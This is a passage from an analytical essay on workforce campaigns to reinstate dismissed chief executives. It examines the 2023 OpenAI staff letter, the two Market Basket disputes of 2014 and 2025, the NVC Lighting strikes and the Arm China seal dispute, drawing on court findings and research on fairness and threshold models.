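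Employees had grounds for the same fear. The Decoder cited a report that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic, and most of the executives were on Altman's side. Toner later argued that staff had been misled. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said employees had heard from early on that either Altman would return at once, with a board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither.

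Toner is right about the settlement, but employees could not have foreseen it on Monday. She had also made the second possibility more believable by telling the executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That remark, which the signatories repeated in their letter as a grievance, gave employees with no strong view of Altman a reason to think the directors might let OpenAI fail.

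### Retaliation and pressure to sign

Toner's other explanation was that staff feared Altman. She said people had seen him retaliate against critics, and some had experienced it. Once colleagues began calling for his return, she said, those people were afraid to object because he might come back and make their lives miserable. In his memo to the directors, Sutskever had also alleged that Altman subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback, but Sutskever had not questioned the colleague who he said was present at their meetings.

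Toner's account is plausible but hard to check. She stood to benefit from it, because a near-unanimous letter looks less damaging to the directors if many signatories were frightened. Her knowledge of retaliation may also have come partly from the same two executives who supplied the memo, so her account and Sutskever's may not be independent. Murati, whom the memo named as a target, already wanted Altman to stay before the letter existed.

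Some employees reported pressure to sign the letter, though not necessarily from Altman. Wccftech relayed such claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI who refused to sign, also said there was pressure, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should have resigned but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent. The signatories had suggested names for the two new "independent" directors they requested, which may be what troubled him. His position shows that not all of the 23 who held out opposed Altman.

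As thezvi notes, a large share of the 23 employees who didn't sign the letter had left OpenAI six months later. In a group that small, a few departures make a large share, and some may have left because they disagreed with the company's direction. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Departures in 2024 could not have frightened anyone into signing in November 2023, but they could make employees who noticed them more reluctant to leave their names off a similar letter in the future.

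OpenAI's exit agreements probably had a less direct effect. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes terms under which departing employees could lose their equity if they criticized the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed such an agreement only to keep his vested shares, and that it also barred him from revealing that it existed. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Current staff may not have known about the provision either, and if so, it cannot have scared them into signing the letter. But it discouraged former colleagues from telling them anything critical about Altman.

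The available accounts are not enough to separate all these motives. A collapse would have made the shares worthless, so an employee who signed to save the company was also protecting their own money. The directors might have told these two motives apart by guaranteeing the share sale under a new chief executive, but they did not. Personal loyalty is just as hard to distinguish from a practical belief that only Altman could keep the investors and researchers together. Someone whose manager asked them to sign may not know whether they agreed out of fear of the manager, fear of Altman or a wish to stand with the team. Fear of collapse probably influenced the most people, because it applied equally to those who admired Altman and those who distrusted him, whether or not they owned shares.

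### What an explanation can do

The directors had little influence over employees' affection for Altman, but they could decide how much to tell them about his dismissal. In *To Justify or Excuse?*, a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt found that people who received an adequate explanation judged a decision fairer, cooperated more, and were less inclined to retaliate or withdraw. Explanations helped most when the outcome was bad for the people affected.

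Shaw and his co-authors based their predictions on fairness theory, which holds that people assess a harmful decision by asking whether they would have been better off if the decision-maker had acted differently, whether the decision-maker could have done so, and whether he or she should have. An excuse addresses the second question by claiming there was no real choice. A justification admits the choice and addresses the third, usually by appealing to a higher purpose. Excuses worked better on average. OpenAI's directors could hardly have offered an excuse, because nobody had forced them to dismiss Altman. They had to justify their choice, and the justification they had was OpenAI's mission, which employees interpreted differently.

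A field experiment that Jerald Greenberg published in 1990 shows how strong the effect can be. A manufacturer that had lost contracts cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, an executive explained the reasons at length, expressed regret and answered questions. At the other, workers got a short announcement. Theft rose at both plants, but much more at the second. The findings apply less directly to OpenAI's staff, who were reacting to something done to their boss. Greenberg's workers had lost some of their own pay, and many of the samples in the meta-analysis also concern decisions about the person who receives the explanation. An explanation that OpenAI's staff found unconvincing might also have made them angrier.

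Most companies avoid the problem by not admitting that they dismissed anyone, so researchers have to infer which departures were forced. Robert Parrino, in a 1997 study that many later researchers copied, counted a departure as forced if the press said it was. He also counted departures by chief executives under 60 unless the company gave a reason such as poor health or another job, or had announced a retirement at least six months in advance. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen later estimated that between 38 and 55 percent of chief-executive departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. Earlier studies had identified considerably fewer departures as forced, so many boards probably give a polite reason for dismissing someone.

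OpenAI's directors were only partly frank about why they dismissed Altman. A blander statement would have given employees less to dispute, although it would have required Altman's cooperation. A more detailed one would have given them something to assess. Instead, staff heard a serious accusation, without the evidence for it, against a man they worked with, from directors most of them hardly knew.

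### Why boards stay vague

Directors have legal reasons to say little. A specific accusation that turns out to be false may lead to a defamation suit, and even a true one may be expensive to defend. In the United States, a chief executive who counts as a public figure must show that the directors knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That makes the suit hard to win, but the directors would still have to hand over documents and testify. Severance pay may also depend on whether the board had cause for the dismissal, so each side's lawyers want to control the wording.

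Pressure can also come from inside the company. Toner said one of OpenAI's lawyers tried to pressure her with what she regarded as an intimidation tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). After she left the board, she was advised to stay quiet during the investigation, according to The TED AI Show.

However, silence may also provoke a lawsuit. In a 2000 study, Allan Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. Claims of wrongful termination were most strongly associated with how people felt their employer had treated them when they were dismissed, and with how much they expected to win. Few of these people could have threatened a company the way a famous chief executive can, so candour may not protect directors as well when they dismiss one.

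OpenAI's directors also had witnesses to protect. If they had published the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, colleagues might well have traced them to Murati, who had to go on working with Altman's allies. But because the directors hid her role, her signature on the letter looked like a vote of confidence from the executive who knew Altman's work best. Sutskever's reversal had a similar effect. Employees who saw both names could not have known that the two had supplied the evidence for the dismissal.

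The directors could have given some examples without exposing anyone. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the board in 2022 that a safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

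These examples might not have persuaded the staff. As Toner acknowledged, Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, and the directors' case depended on how many there were. Employees who liked Altman might have thought a list of three was petty. The directors might have done better to announce an outside investigation on the Friday, with a named law firm and a date for its findings. They could then have kept their witnesses anonymous and still given employees something to wait for. OpenAI got such an investigation only through the settlement that brought Altman back.

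### How signatures produce more signatures

Employees deciding whether to sign also look at what their colleagues are doing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has, while a cautious person may wait for nearly everyone else.

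Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and everyone can see how many have signed a letter. Twenty employees sign at once. Another 30 will sign once they see 20 names, 30 more once they see 50, and the last 20 once they see 80, so all 100 end up signing. Now suppose the second group needs to see 21 names instead. Only the first 20 sign, although 30 people need just one more signature than before and the other 70 have not changed their requirements.

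Let F(x) be the number of employees whose threshold is x or lower. When x people have signed, F(x) are willing to, so the total keeps rising while F(x) is greater than x and stops when the two are equal. In the first version of the firm, F(20) is 50, so signing continues. In the second, F(20) is 20, so it stops. If a manager in the second version persuades one more person to sign, all 100 end up signing.

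Granovetter concluded that similar groups can behave very differently, so an outcome is a poor guide to what the members wanted. A board that received 100 signatures from the first firm would think it had lost all its support, and a board that received 20 from the second would think it was fairly safe, even though the two workforces differed much less than those conclusions suggest.

At OpenAI, the published counts fit this model but do not prove it. After the early count of about 505 names, Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded more than 650 at 11:45 a.m., 700 at 2:11 p.m. and 737 at 6:58 p.m., without giving a time zone. Employees Lilian Weng and Will Depue posted counts of 650 and, later, 730, according to The Decoder, so their colleagues could see how few people had not signed.

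But the numbers would have looked much the same if people had decided independently and signed when they woke up or heard about the letter. Of the roughly 120 employees who had not signed at 11:45, about 50 signed in the next two and a half hours. About 37 of the remaining 70 then signed over nearly five hours. Signing therefore slowed even relative to the number of people left, whereas mounting pressure on the holdouts might be expected to speed it up. The slowdown does not rule out a threshold effect, since the last people to sign may have been the most reluctant.

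The period before the first public count is more revealing, but no published figures show how the list grew from the first name to the 505th, by which point about two-thirds of the staff had signed. Saturday night's messages of support may have helped it grow, because they showed employees how many colleagues backed Altman before anyone had to threaten to resign. Senior names probably helped too. Granovetter's basic model counts every person equally, but an employee is likely to give more weight to the chief technology officer's signature than to one from a stranger in another department.

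Sutskever behaved like someone with a high threshold. CTech reported from the trial that he did not know about the staff revolt at first and changed sides after learning that most employees might leave.

### Insincere signatures and conditional threats

A person who signs because others have signed may still be sincere. Several kinds of people could have signed the OpenAI letter, and only one kind would have been hiding a contrary private view, a practice the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification.

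| What the signatory privately wants | What the signatory would do if Altman stayed out | What the signature amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Altman back | Leave, whatever colleagues do | A sincere wish and a firm threat |
| Altman back | Leave only if most colleagues leave | A sincere wish and a conditional threat |
| Altman back | Stay | A sincere wish and a bluff |
| Altman gone, but not if the company collapses | Possibly leave, if the company is failing | A sincere choice of the lesser harm |
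| Altman gone, even at some risk to the company | Stay, if enough others do | Preference falsification, if fear or social pressure led to the signature |

Sutskever belongs in the fourth row, by his own testimony. The employees who told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft could belong in the second or the third. They may not have known which, because they never had to decide whether to leave. A researcher who would hate to leave OpenAI might still follow the rest of the team. If Toner is right, some signatories belong in the last row, but nobody has published an estimate of how many, and her account is consistent with a few dozen or a few hundred.

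The difference matters to a board deciding whether to give way. Staff who falsify their preferences want the board to hold out, and a secret ballot could reveal that. A ballot is little use with staff who would leave only if others did, because their answer depends on everyone else's. They may all leave even though none of them wants to, or all stay if the board first persuades enough of their colleagues to say publicly that they are staying. At OpenAI, the directors would have had to persuade people to whom they had explained almost nothing, while the executives closest to the staff were signing the letter.

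## Market Basket: a workforce that restored its chief executive in 2014 and could not in 2025

Market Basket is a New England supermarket chain that one family has owned for more than a century. In June 2014 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, and a revolt by staff and customers brought him back in just over nine weeks. In 2025 a different board dismissed him again, for similar reasons, and he did not return. Because the company and the leader were the same, comparing the two disputes helps show when a loyal workforce can overrule a board.

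### The summer of 2014

Athanasios and Efrosini Demoulas, immigrants from Greece, opened the first store in 1917, and their sons George and Telemachus later took over the business. After George died unexpectedly, his branch came to believe that Telemachus's branch was trying to take the company from them. *Post-Trial Opinion* (2026), by the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster, recounts that George's branch sued in 1990, alleging among other things that Telemachus's branch had fraudulently transferred shares to itself. The Massachusetts courts ruled for George's branch. The two branches still had to run the company together, so each chose two directors and they agreed on three more.

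Arthur T. is Telemachus's son. (The initial distinguishes him from his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, who led the other branch.) He had worked at Market Basket full time since the 1970s when he became chief executive in 2008. In 2012 he told the directors, "There's only one boss in the company." When a relative who had usually backed him changed sides, George's branch gained a majority of the shares and used it to take control of the board. On 23 June 2014 the directors dismissed him for failing to give them information and to meet with them when they asked. He later admitted not providing the information. They replaced him with two executives from outside the company, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch.

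Market Basket then had 71 stores and about 25,000 non-union employees. Senior managers organized the first protests, and on 18 July office and warehouse staff walked out, which cut off deliveries to the stores. The company dismissed eight of the organizers two days later, but the rallies grew. Customers shopped at rival supermarkets and taped the receipts to Market Basket's windows. Many suppliers refused to fill orders. Bill Shea, a director who supported Arthur T., later testified that "all the stores eventually closed", but news reports at the time described most of them as open, with bare shelves and few shoppers.

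Market Basket lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. Its workers had no other employer they could move to together, as OpenAI's staff had threatened to do. Their power came from keeping food from reaching the stores, and from customers who stayed away and promised to come back if Arthur T. did. In July, he proposed that he and his three sisters, Frances, Glorianne and Caren, buy out their cousins. On 27 August the two sides agreed on a price of $1.6 billion, which Arthur T. and his sisters borrowed. He returned to work immediately, and the sale closed in December.

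Arthur T. says he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. Laster found that Arthur T. never told his top lieutenant to lock the stores, but asked more than once whether store managers would do it if the other branch of the family dismissed him. Describing the revolt as a spontaneous rising from the shop floor is therefore misleading. But organizers at the top could not have made customers drive to a more expensive supermarket for weeks, and many of the workers who joined risked wages they could not easily replace.

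### Why staff backed an heir

Employees had practical reasons to want Arthur T. back. He had a reputation for paying decent wages and keeping prices low, according to NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026). When the company's profit-sharing plan lost about $46 million in the 2008 financial crisis, he had the company make up the loss. Many store managers had started as baggers or clerks and owed their careers to promotion from within. Staff also told reporters that he remembered their names and asked after sick relatives.

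Arthur T. was a grandson of the founders, which in Weber's scheme suggests traditional authority more than charisma. He appealed to tradition himself in January 2025, when he told the directors that one person had always made the company's decisions about property, first his grandfather, then his father, and "now it's me". But descent cannot explain why staff preferred him to his cousin Arthur S., who had the same grandparents and was also eligible to lead the company. Unlike his cousin, Arthur T. had spent decades working among the employees and had given them money and attention.

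This fits Weber's view that followers confer charisma and expect to benefit from it. It also suggests that a leader can attract the devotion people associate with founders without having founded the company. After his return, Arthur T. began to distinguish "working" shareholders from "non-working" ones, meaning his sisters. The distinction implied that working in the business gave someone a better claim to run it than owning it did, an idea likely to appeal to employees without shares.

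### Alliances between managers and workers

Pagano and Volpin (2005) offer a less flattering explanation for this kind of generosity in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*. They argue that managers who value their position but own few shares are natural allies of the workers. Such managers can offer good terms of employment mostly at other shareholders' expense, which gives the workers a reason to help them resist a takeover.

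Their model starts with how a manager gets people to work hard. Let *q* be the chance that he catches a shirking worker, *e* the pay that would just make up for the effort of working hard, *w* the wage and *v* the wage available elsewhere. A worker caught shirking earns only *v*, so working hard is worthwhile only if *q*(*w* − *v*) is at least *e*. The lowest wage that meets this condition is *v* + *e*/*q*, so a manager who supervises less closely has to pay more.

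Suppose close supervision would save the company *D* in wages, but the manager would give up an easier life and some popularity, which are worth *b* to him. If he owns a fraction *s* of the shares, he receives only *sD* of the saving, so he will supervise closely only if *sD* is at least *b*. An outsider who takes over the company, whom Pagano and Volpin call a raider, must buy a controlling stake and so receives much more of the saving. The raider will want to supervise closely and cut wages, so the workers prefer the existing manager.

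The manager can also deter the raider by putting a fraction *L* of the workers on long-term contracts that the raider cannot renegotiate. Other shareholders will not sell for less than their shares will be worth after the takeover, so the raider profits only on the fraction *t* already held before the bid. Without the contracts, a bid that costs *c* is worthwhile only if *tD* exceeds *c*. The contracts reduce the raider's gain to *t*(1 − *L*)*D*. When *L* equals 1 − *c*/(*tD*), the gain only equals the cost, and the raider stays away.

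For example, suppose close supervision would save $100 million. A manager with 1 percent of the shares would gain $1 million from it, so he will pay the higher wages instead if he values his easier life at $10 million. A raider who already owns 5 percent would gain $5 million from a takeover that costs $2 million to attempt. But if the manager gives 60 percent of the workers long-term contracts, only $40 million of the saving remains. The raider's share is then $2 million, which only covers the cost of the bid and leaves no profit.

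Pagano and Volpin call these contracts a "shark repellent". Workers can also act as "white squires", actively defending the manager by refusing to sell shares they own, lobbying or demonstrating. Market Basket in 2014 resembles this second defence, which can work even where the law does little to protect employment contracts.

There is some evidence for the theory. Pagano and Volpin cite research by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that after American states passed laws against takeovers in the 1980s, annual wages rose by 1 to 2 percent more at firms incorporated there than in a comparison group. In 2009 Henrik Cronqvist and four co-authors used Swedish data matching public companies with individual workers to show that chief executives with more control over their companies paid workers more, but less so when they held a larger financial stake. The extra pay went especially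 to people close to the chief executive, such as senior executives and headquarters staff. Cronqvist and his co-authors thought these chief executives paid more to make wage bargaining easier and to improve relations with the people around them, which they could do without planning to recruit defenders.

*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* (2019) provides more direct evidence. It reports that substantial employee voting rights entrench managers and let them make acquisitions that reduce the company's value. After such deals, companies with large employee shareholdings were less likely to receive a takeover bid within three years. Employees supported managers only if the managers treated them well, so their support had more to do with that treatment than with loyalty to a particular person.

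Market Basket fits part of this theory. Arthur T. was generous to employees, his cousins bore about half the cost, and the employees defended him when the cousins took control. But the theory concerns companies with scattered shareholders who might sell to a raider, and Market Basket had a handful of owners who had known one another all their lives. Arthur T. also differed from the manager in the theory, who has a tiny stake and wants an easy life. He insisted on making the decisions himself, and by 2024 the company was earning about $620 million before interest, tax and depreciation on about $7 billion of sales, a high margin for a supermarket. Good pay may have contributed to those earnings by keeping experienced staff, in which case the owners benefited too.

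### What the walkout protected

Employees in 2014 may therefore have protected a well-run company from owners who would have damaged it. They feared the cousins would take out more cash or sell the chain. After Arthur T. returned, the chain grew to 90 stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. In a private assessment in 2024, Steve Collins, one of the directors who later dismissed him, gave him an A for running the business. Laster found that even the boycott eventually helped the company, because it made customers more loyal.

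This is a reasonable defence of what the staff did, but nobody knows how the company would have fared under the cousins. Calling them bad owners also leaves out that they had won in court against Arthur T.'s side of the family. The walkout was also dangerous, because if the talks had lasted much longer, employees might have bankrupted the company they wanted to save and harmed colleagues who had not chosen to take part.

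The victory also left Arthur T. with less oversight. Four of the five directors elected after the buyout had served on the old board, and the directors made his personal lawyer the corporate secretary. She later testified that she drafted the minutes to protect management. At the trial, he could not think of anything he wanted that those directors had voted against. He was entrenched for several years, but only because his sisters allowed it. Together they could outvote him at any time, because the buyout had given each of them 20.4 percent of the shares and him 28.4 percent, with the rest in a trust for the siblings' children.

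### The second dismissal

The sisters had backed him against their cousins, but they later came to share the cousins' complaint. In 2019 Glorianne praised his management in a letter but added that "support doesn't mean Blind Compliance". She asked for better communication and for the other owners to be included. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters put three new directors on the five-member board: Collins, an investor; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer; and Michael Keyes, who worked in property. Arthur T. refused to meet Collins or Hachigian before they joined, and afterwards he would not give them his mobile number.

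In August 2024 the new directors asked Arthur T. for budgets, a say over building projects costing more than $10 million, and presentations from other executives. They also asked him to accept that his children would not succeed him, and asked the company not to celebrate the 2014 walkout. Five days later a publicity campaign for the walkout's tenth anniversary went ahead, and Arthur T. did nothing to stop it. In January 2025 he asked each director whether they would dismiss him despite the company's results. Collins and Hachigian said they would, depending on the circumstances.

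That spring the directors heard that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides if anything happened to him. One report came from Frances's son Michael, who ran the delicatessen and seafood departments. Hachigian then called a retired executive, who had heard the same thing. Neither source was ideal, since Michael's mother was one of the sisters and Hachigian did not try to verify what he was told. The directors then learned that Arthur T. had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014, and that he had not consulted the board. On 28 May they suspended him along with two senior lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law.

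The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees, and concluded that Arthur T. had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. His spokesperson called the investigation "a farcical cover for a hostile takeover", according to CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*. Quinn Emanuel was hardly neutral, because it had advised the directors before the suspension and later represented them in court. But several employees told its lawyers that the lieutenants had encouraged a walkout, and Arthur T. never disputed the report's conclusions. He denied knowing of any such plan, but Laster did not find the denial credible.

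Mediation failed, and on 9 September the directors dismissed Arthur T. They asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, to confirm that the dismissal was valid, and he countersued to get his job back. After a trial in December, Laster ruled for the directors on 20 April 2026. He applied the business judgment rule, under which a court does not second-guess directors who act in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. He found that Arthur T. had not proved his claim that the directors acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters. The ruling is good evidence that the directors had reason to fear a walkout, but weaker evidence that enough employees would have joined one.

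### Why 2025 went differently

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners opposed to Arthur T. | Cousins with just over half of the shares, who agreed to sell | Sisters with about 61 percent, whose board said the company was not for sale |
| The board's reasons | He withheld information and would not meet the directors | He resisted oversight, and his allies were planning a work stoppage |
| The organizers | At work when the protests began; the company dismissed eight after the walkout | The board suspended his main lieutenants on the same day as him |
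| Who took over | Two executives from outside | Existing executives, then the long-serving chief financial officer |
| The stores | Bare shelves and few customers | No mass walkout, and the company performed well |

Before suspending Arthur T., the directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and they formed a committee that excluded Shea, who they thought would warn him. When they suspended him, they also removed the lieutenants, who were the people most likely to start a protest. In the threshold model, removing the people who would start a protest can be enough to prevent it, even if many others would have joined.

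But Laster found that two of the lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties that spring and summer to press employees to support Arthur T., until the company obtained an injunction. Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas' ousting was valid, judge rules* names Joseph Schmidt and Tom Gordon as executives whom the company dismissed and barred from its property. Arthur T.'s supporters also ran a website and promoted a newspaper article that called for a boycott. Many employees must have heard these appeals, but they kept working.

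Support for a walkout may have weakened before the board acted. In January 2025 Collins and Hachigian asked a retired executive whether staff would walk out or customers would boycott if something happened to Arthur T. He doubted either would happen. He was well placed to judge, because Laster's source for this conversation is testimony from Trainor, who also testified about locking the stores in 2014.

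Ownership mattered too. In 2014 the cousins could escape their losses by selling, and Arthur T. was ready to buy. In 2025 the sisters did not want to sell, so employees would have had to keep the stores shut until the sisters changed their minds or lost much of what they owned. Many employees may have thought they could not win, or that this was a quarrel within the side of the family they had supported in 2014.

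Employees also had less reason to fear a new chief executive in 2025 than in 2014. The board promised to keep the low prices and the profit sharing, and it named Don Mulligan, the chief financial officer for 26 years, interim chief executive. Employees who had wanted Arthur T. mainly because he protected their pay no longer needed him as much. If that reduced their support for him, financial interest had been a larger part of it in 2014 than the rallies suggested. But some employees may have kept quiet out of fear, because they had seen his allies suspended.

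Customers had no such reason to hide their views. After the ruling, shoppers told Boston 25 News that they felt sorry for Arthur T., but they were still shopping at Market Basket. One wanted the company to "just keep the low prices". NHPR noted that prices had been rising, perhaps because of inflation, tariffs or the new leadership. If the company cut profit sharing or raised prices much further, staff and customers might have a reason to want him back.

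## NVC Lighting, Arm China and Uber: three staff campaigns with different endings

Two years before the first Market Basket walkout, factory workers in China went on strike to bring back the founder of NVC Lighting, then the country's largest lighting manufacturer. Distributors and suppliers supported him by stopping trade with the company, and he returned. The board dismissed him again nineteen months later, and a court eventually convicted him of offences involving the company's money. Staff also campaigned for dismissed or departed chief executives at Arm China and Uber. Possession of a company seal mattered more than staff support at Arm China, and more than a thousand signatures had no visible effect at Uber.

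### The strike at NVC Lighting

Wu Changjiang founded NVC in 1998. Andrew Yan of the investment firm SAIF Partners invested $22 million in 2006, when the company was close to bankruptcy, according to Yang and Huo (2012), who covered the dispute for a Chinese trade newspaper. NVC listed in Hong Kong in 2010, and the French electrical group Schneider Electric became a major shareholder a year later. Yang and Huo say these investments reduced Wu's stake to less than 20 percent. EdisonReport's *Trouble at China's NVC* gives 19 percent, but the South China Morning Post's *Shares in crisis-hit NVC lose 25pc* gives 38 percent. On either figure, Wu was the largest shareholder but did not have a majority.

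Wu resigned as chairman and chief executive on 24 May 2012, citing his health, and Yan became chairman. On 12 July most senior managers, together with distributors and suppliers, met the directors and asked for Wu's return. They also wanted board seats for managers and distributors, share options for senior managers and core employees, and the departure of some executives. According to the South China Morning Post, they threatened "further action" if the board refused.

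Workers walked out the next day at plants in Huizhou and Wanzhou and at the Chongqing office, and all 36 of NVC's exclusive regional distributors suspended their orders. According to NVC Lighting's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2012* (2012), only two of its five production bases were on strike, but they made its complete light fittings, which brought in almost half of its revenue, and the distributors served more than 3,000 outlets. Caixin's *Suppliers Stop Deliveries to NVC Lighting* (2012) says the strike lasted one day, but the company told the stock exchange that it ran from 13 to 27 July. The company's dates are more credible because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a stoppage that hurt its share price. It is unclear how many people took part.

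The strikers wanted Wu reappointed, but they also wanted higher pay and a promise of no retaliation. One employee told Yang and Huo that staff were calling for the return of their "spiritual leader", a phrase close to Weber's idea of charisma. She also complained that the new managers did not know the industry and never talked to staff. Some workers wanted Schneider out because they thought a foreign company was taking over a Chinese brand. Yan made matters worse by saying "who cares" about the strike.

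The distributors had a more direct financial interest. Wu had let them take goods on credit and pay after selling them. He also admitted to the company's investigators that ten distributors had personally lent him money in return for a business opportunity he referred to them. A new chief executive might have tightened the credit, and the lenders were presumably more likely to be repaid if Wu got his job back.

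Two executives who had come from Schneider resigned at the strikers' request, but on 14 August the board announced that reappointing Wu as chairman would be inappropriate. The shares fell by 28 percent. By then most suppliers had stopped deliveries, and the factories had enough stock for only a few days' production, the South China Morning Post reported. Wu's cousin owned one of NVC's suppliers. On 20 August Wu called suppliers to a meeting in Chongqing and asked them to resume deliveries. This suggests he had influence over them but does not prove that he organized the stoppage.

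The directors had therefore survived the strike without giving way on Wu. A new shareholder, Elec-Tech, changed their position. The manufacturer, run by Wang Donglei, bought shares from Wu and acquired a 20 percent stake, which it later raised to about 27 percent, according to LEDinside's *Elech-Tech Takes Over NVC Lighting Management*. In a stock-exchange filing, NVC Lighting (2013) welcomed Wang to the board and reappointed Wu as chief executive from 11 January. Shareholders elected Wu a director that June.

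The campaign probably helped Wu by showing Wang and the other investors how hard NVC was to run without him. But NVC was already in trouble before the strike began. Profit attributable to shareholders fell by 84 percent in the first half of 2012, which the company blamed on weak demand, higher costs and Wu's resignation. A $7.9 million provision for money NVC might never recover from parties connected with Wu accounted for more than a fifth of the fall in pre-tax profit.

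### What NVC's directors knew in 2012

Yang and Huo describe several occasions when Wu had bypassed the board. In 2007 he signed an agreement to buy a company without telling the directors. In 2008 he built the Wanzhou plant without their knowledge, and his own property company took land intended for NVC. He admitted he had been wrong about the land. In 2011 he moved the headquarters to Chongqing although the board objected.

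In August 2012 the investigators found that, at the time of the 2010 share listing, Wu had arranged for five or six people, including his former wife, to buy HK$100 million of NVC shares on behalf of employees and distributors. They also found that he had passed a property opportunity to a developer in which his wife had held shares. Wu said that he was not the ultimate owner of the NVC shares and that the distributors' loans had nothing to do with the company.

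The directors knew about concealment and conflicts of interest well before they took Wu back. Yan had said Wu could return if he explained the matters under investigation, dealt with any transactions that broke the listing rules, and promised to act within the board's rules. Wu published his refusal online the day before the strike began, so the strikers knew at least some of this, but the investigators' findings came later.

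Most of the conduct that the company later took Wu to court over dates from after his return. According to NVC Lighting's 2014 annual report (*2014年報*), he pledged an NVC subsidiary's deposits as security for other companies' bank loans without the board's knowledge. The pledges totalled RMB 160 million by the end of 2013 and grew by another RMB 415.5 million in 2014. NVC recovered about RMB 25 million. When the borrowers did not repay, the banks took the remaining RMB 551 million, or about $90 million.

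The 2012 campaign did harm by helping return Wu to a job in which he could make the pledges. It could not have delayed their discovery, because he had not yet made them. The directors share the blame, because they already had good reason to supervise him closely when they reappointed him. For a while the decision seemed to have worked. Attributable profit rose from RMB 8 million in 2012 to RMB 245 million in 2013, although this was still less than half the 2011 figure. In 2014 NVC lost RMB 354 million.

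On 8 August 2014 the board dismissed Wu and three vice-presidents, one of them his brother. Wu refused to accept the decision, and workers loyal to him would not hand over the Wanzhou plant, which accounted for 25 to 30 percent of sales. About 2,000 workers there were believed to be on leave, according to LEDinside's *NVC Lighting UK Arm Unaffected By Parent Company Boardroom Dispute* (2014). That is about 23 percent of the 8,785 people NVC employed at the end of 2013, but an unknown number of them may have been on leave only because they had no work to do.

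This time staff could not bring Wu back. Two subsidiaries stopped operating for more than two months, but the new management moved the headquarters to Huizhou and kept the rest of the business running with 36 exclusive distributors. Revenue for the year fell by only 8 percent. Wang, who had helped Wu return, now opposed him, and shareholders voted Wu off the board that same month (Toh, *NVC Lighting founder probed by mainland authorities*). Police detained Wu in December. Prosecutors approved his arrest on 12 January 2015, and a court in Huizhou convicted him in 2016 of misappropriating company funds.

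### What a company seal does

NVC's board could vote Wu out, but it had to wait for control of the Chongqing business. Arm China's board had a similar problem, made worse by how companies act under Chinese law. A company in China usually shows its consent to a document by having someone stamp it with the company's official seal, or chop.

A company is generally presumed to have agreed to a document that carries its seal. Hogan Lovells' *China contract boot camp* describes a company that faced a claim for a large sum under an agreement its local managers said they had never seen. Experts examined the seal at the court's request and found it genuine. Whoever holds the seal can therefore create obligations that the directors know nothing about.

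Each company also has one legal representative, named on its business licence. According to Above the Law's *Getting a China Contract Properly Chopped* (2014), this person's signature binds the company even without the seal. Shareholders can limit the representative's powers in the company's articles, but the law firm Pinsent Masons warns that the limits do not affect outsiders who deal with the representative in good faith.

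A vote to dismiss a chief executive who is also the legal representative and holds the seal does not change the public registration. Zhang, Xu and Li, lawyers at King & Wood, explain that a replaced legal representative must hand over the seal, but that if he or she refuses, the company may be liable for agreements that person makes. They conclude that removing an executive under the articles does not necessarily give investors control in practice.

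The directors could try to register a new representative, but whoever holds the seal may be able to block the application. Making a second seal is risky because outsiders might then face two seals that both appear valid. Conventus Law (2020) notes that a second seal may bind a company even if the company never recorded it with the authorities. China has since made it easier to replace a legal representative. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) lists the legal representative system among the reforms in China's revised Company Law, which took effect on 1 July 2024. The incoming representative now signs the application to register the change, so the outgoing one can no longer block it by withholding a signature.

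### Allen Wu's two years at Arm China

Arm, a British company that designs processors used in most mobile phones, put its Chinese business into a joint venture in 2018. It kept a minority stake, and Chinese investors including the private-equity firm Hopu held the rest. Allen Wu was the venture's chairman and chief executive.

The case against him began when a whistleblower, supported by current and former employees, alleged "serious irregularities", according to Wccftech's *ARM Faces a Boardroom Revolt as It Seeks to Remove the CEO*. Caixin's *SoftBank's Arm Ltd Says China CEO Fired for Serious Irregularities* (2020) cited sources who said he had set up an investment fund without the board's knowledge. Arm China replied that it had conducted its business and investments properly. On 4 June 2020, after an internal investigation, the board voted to remove him.

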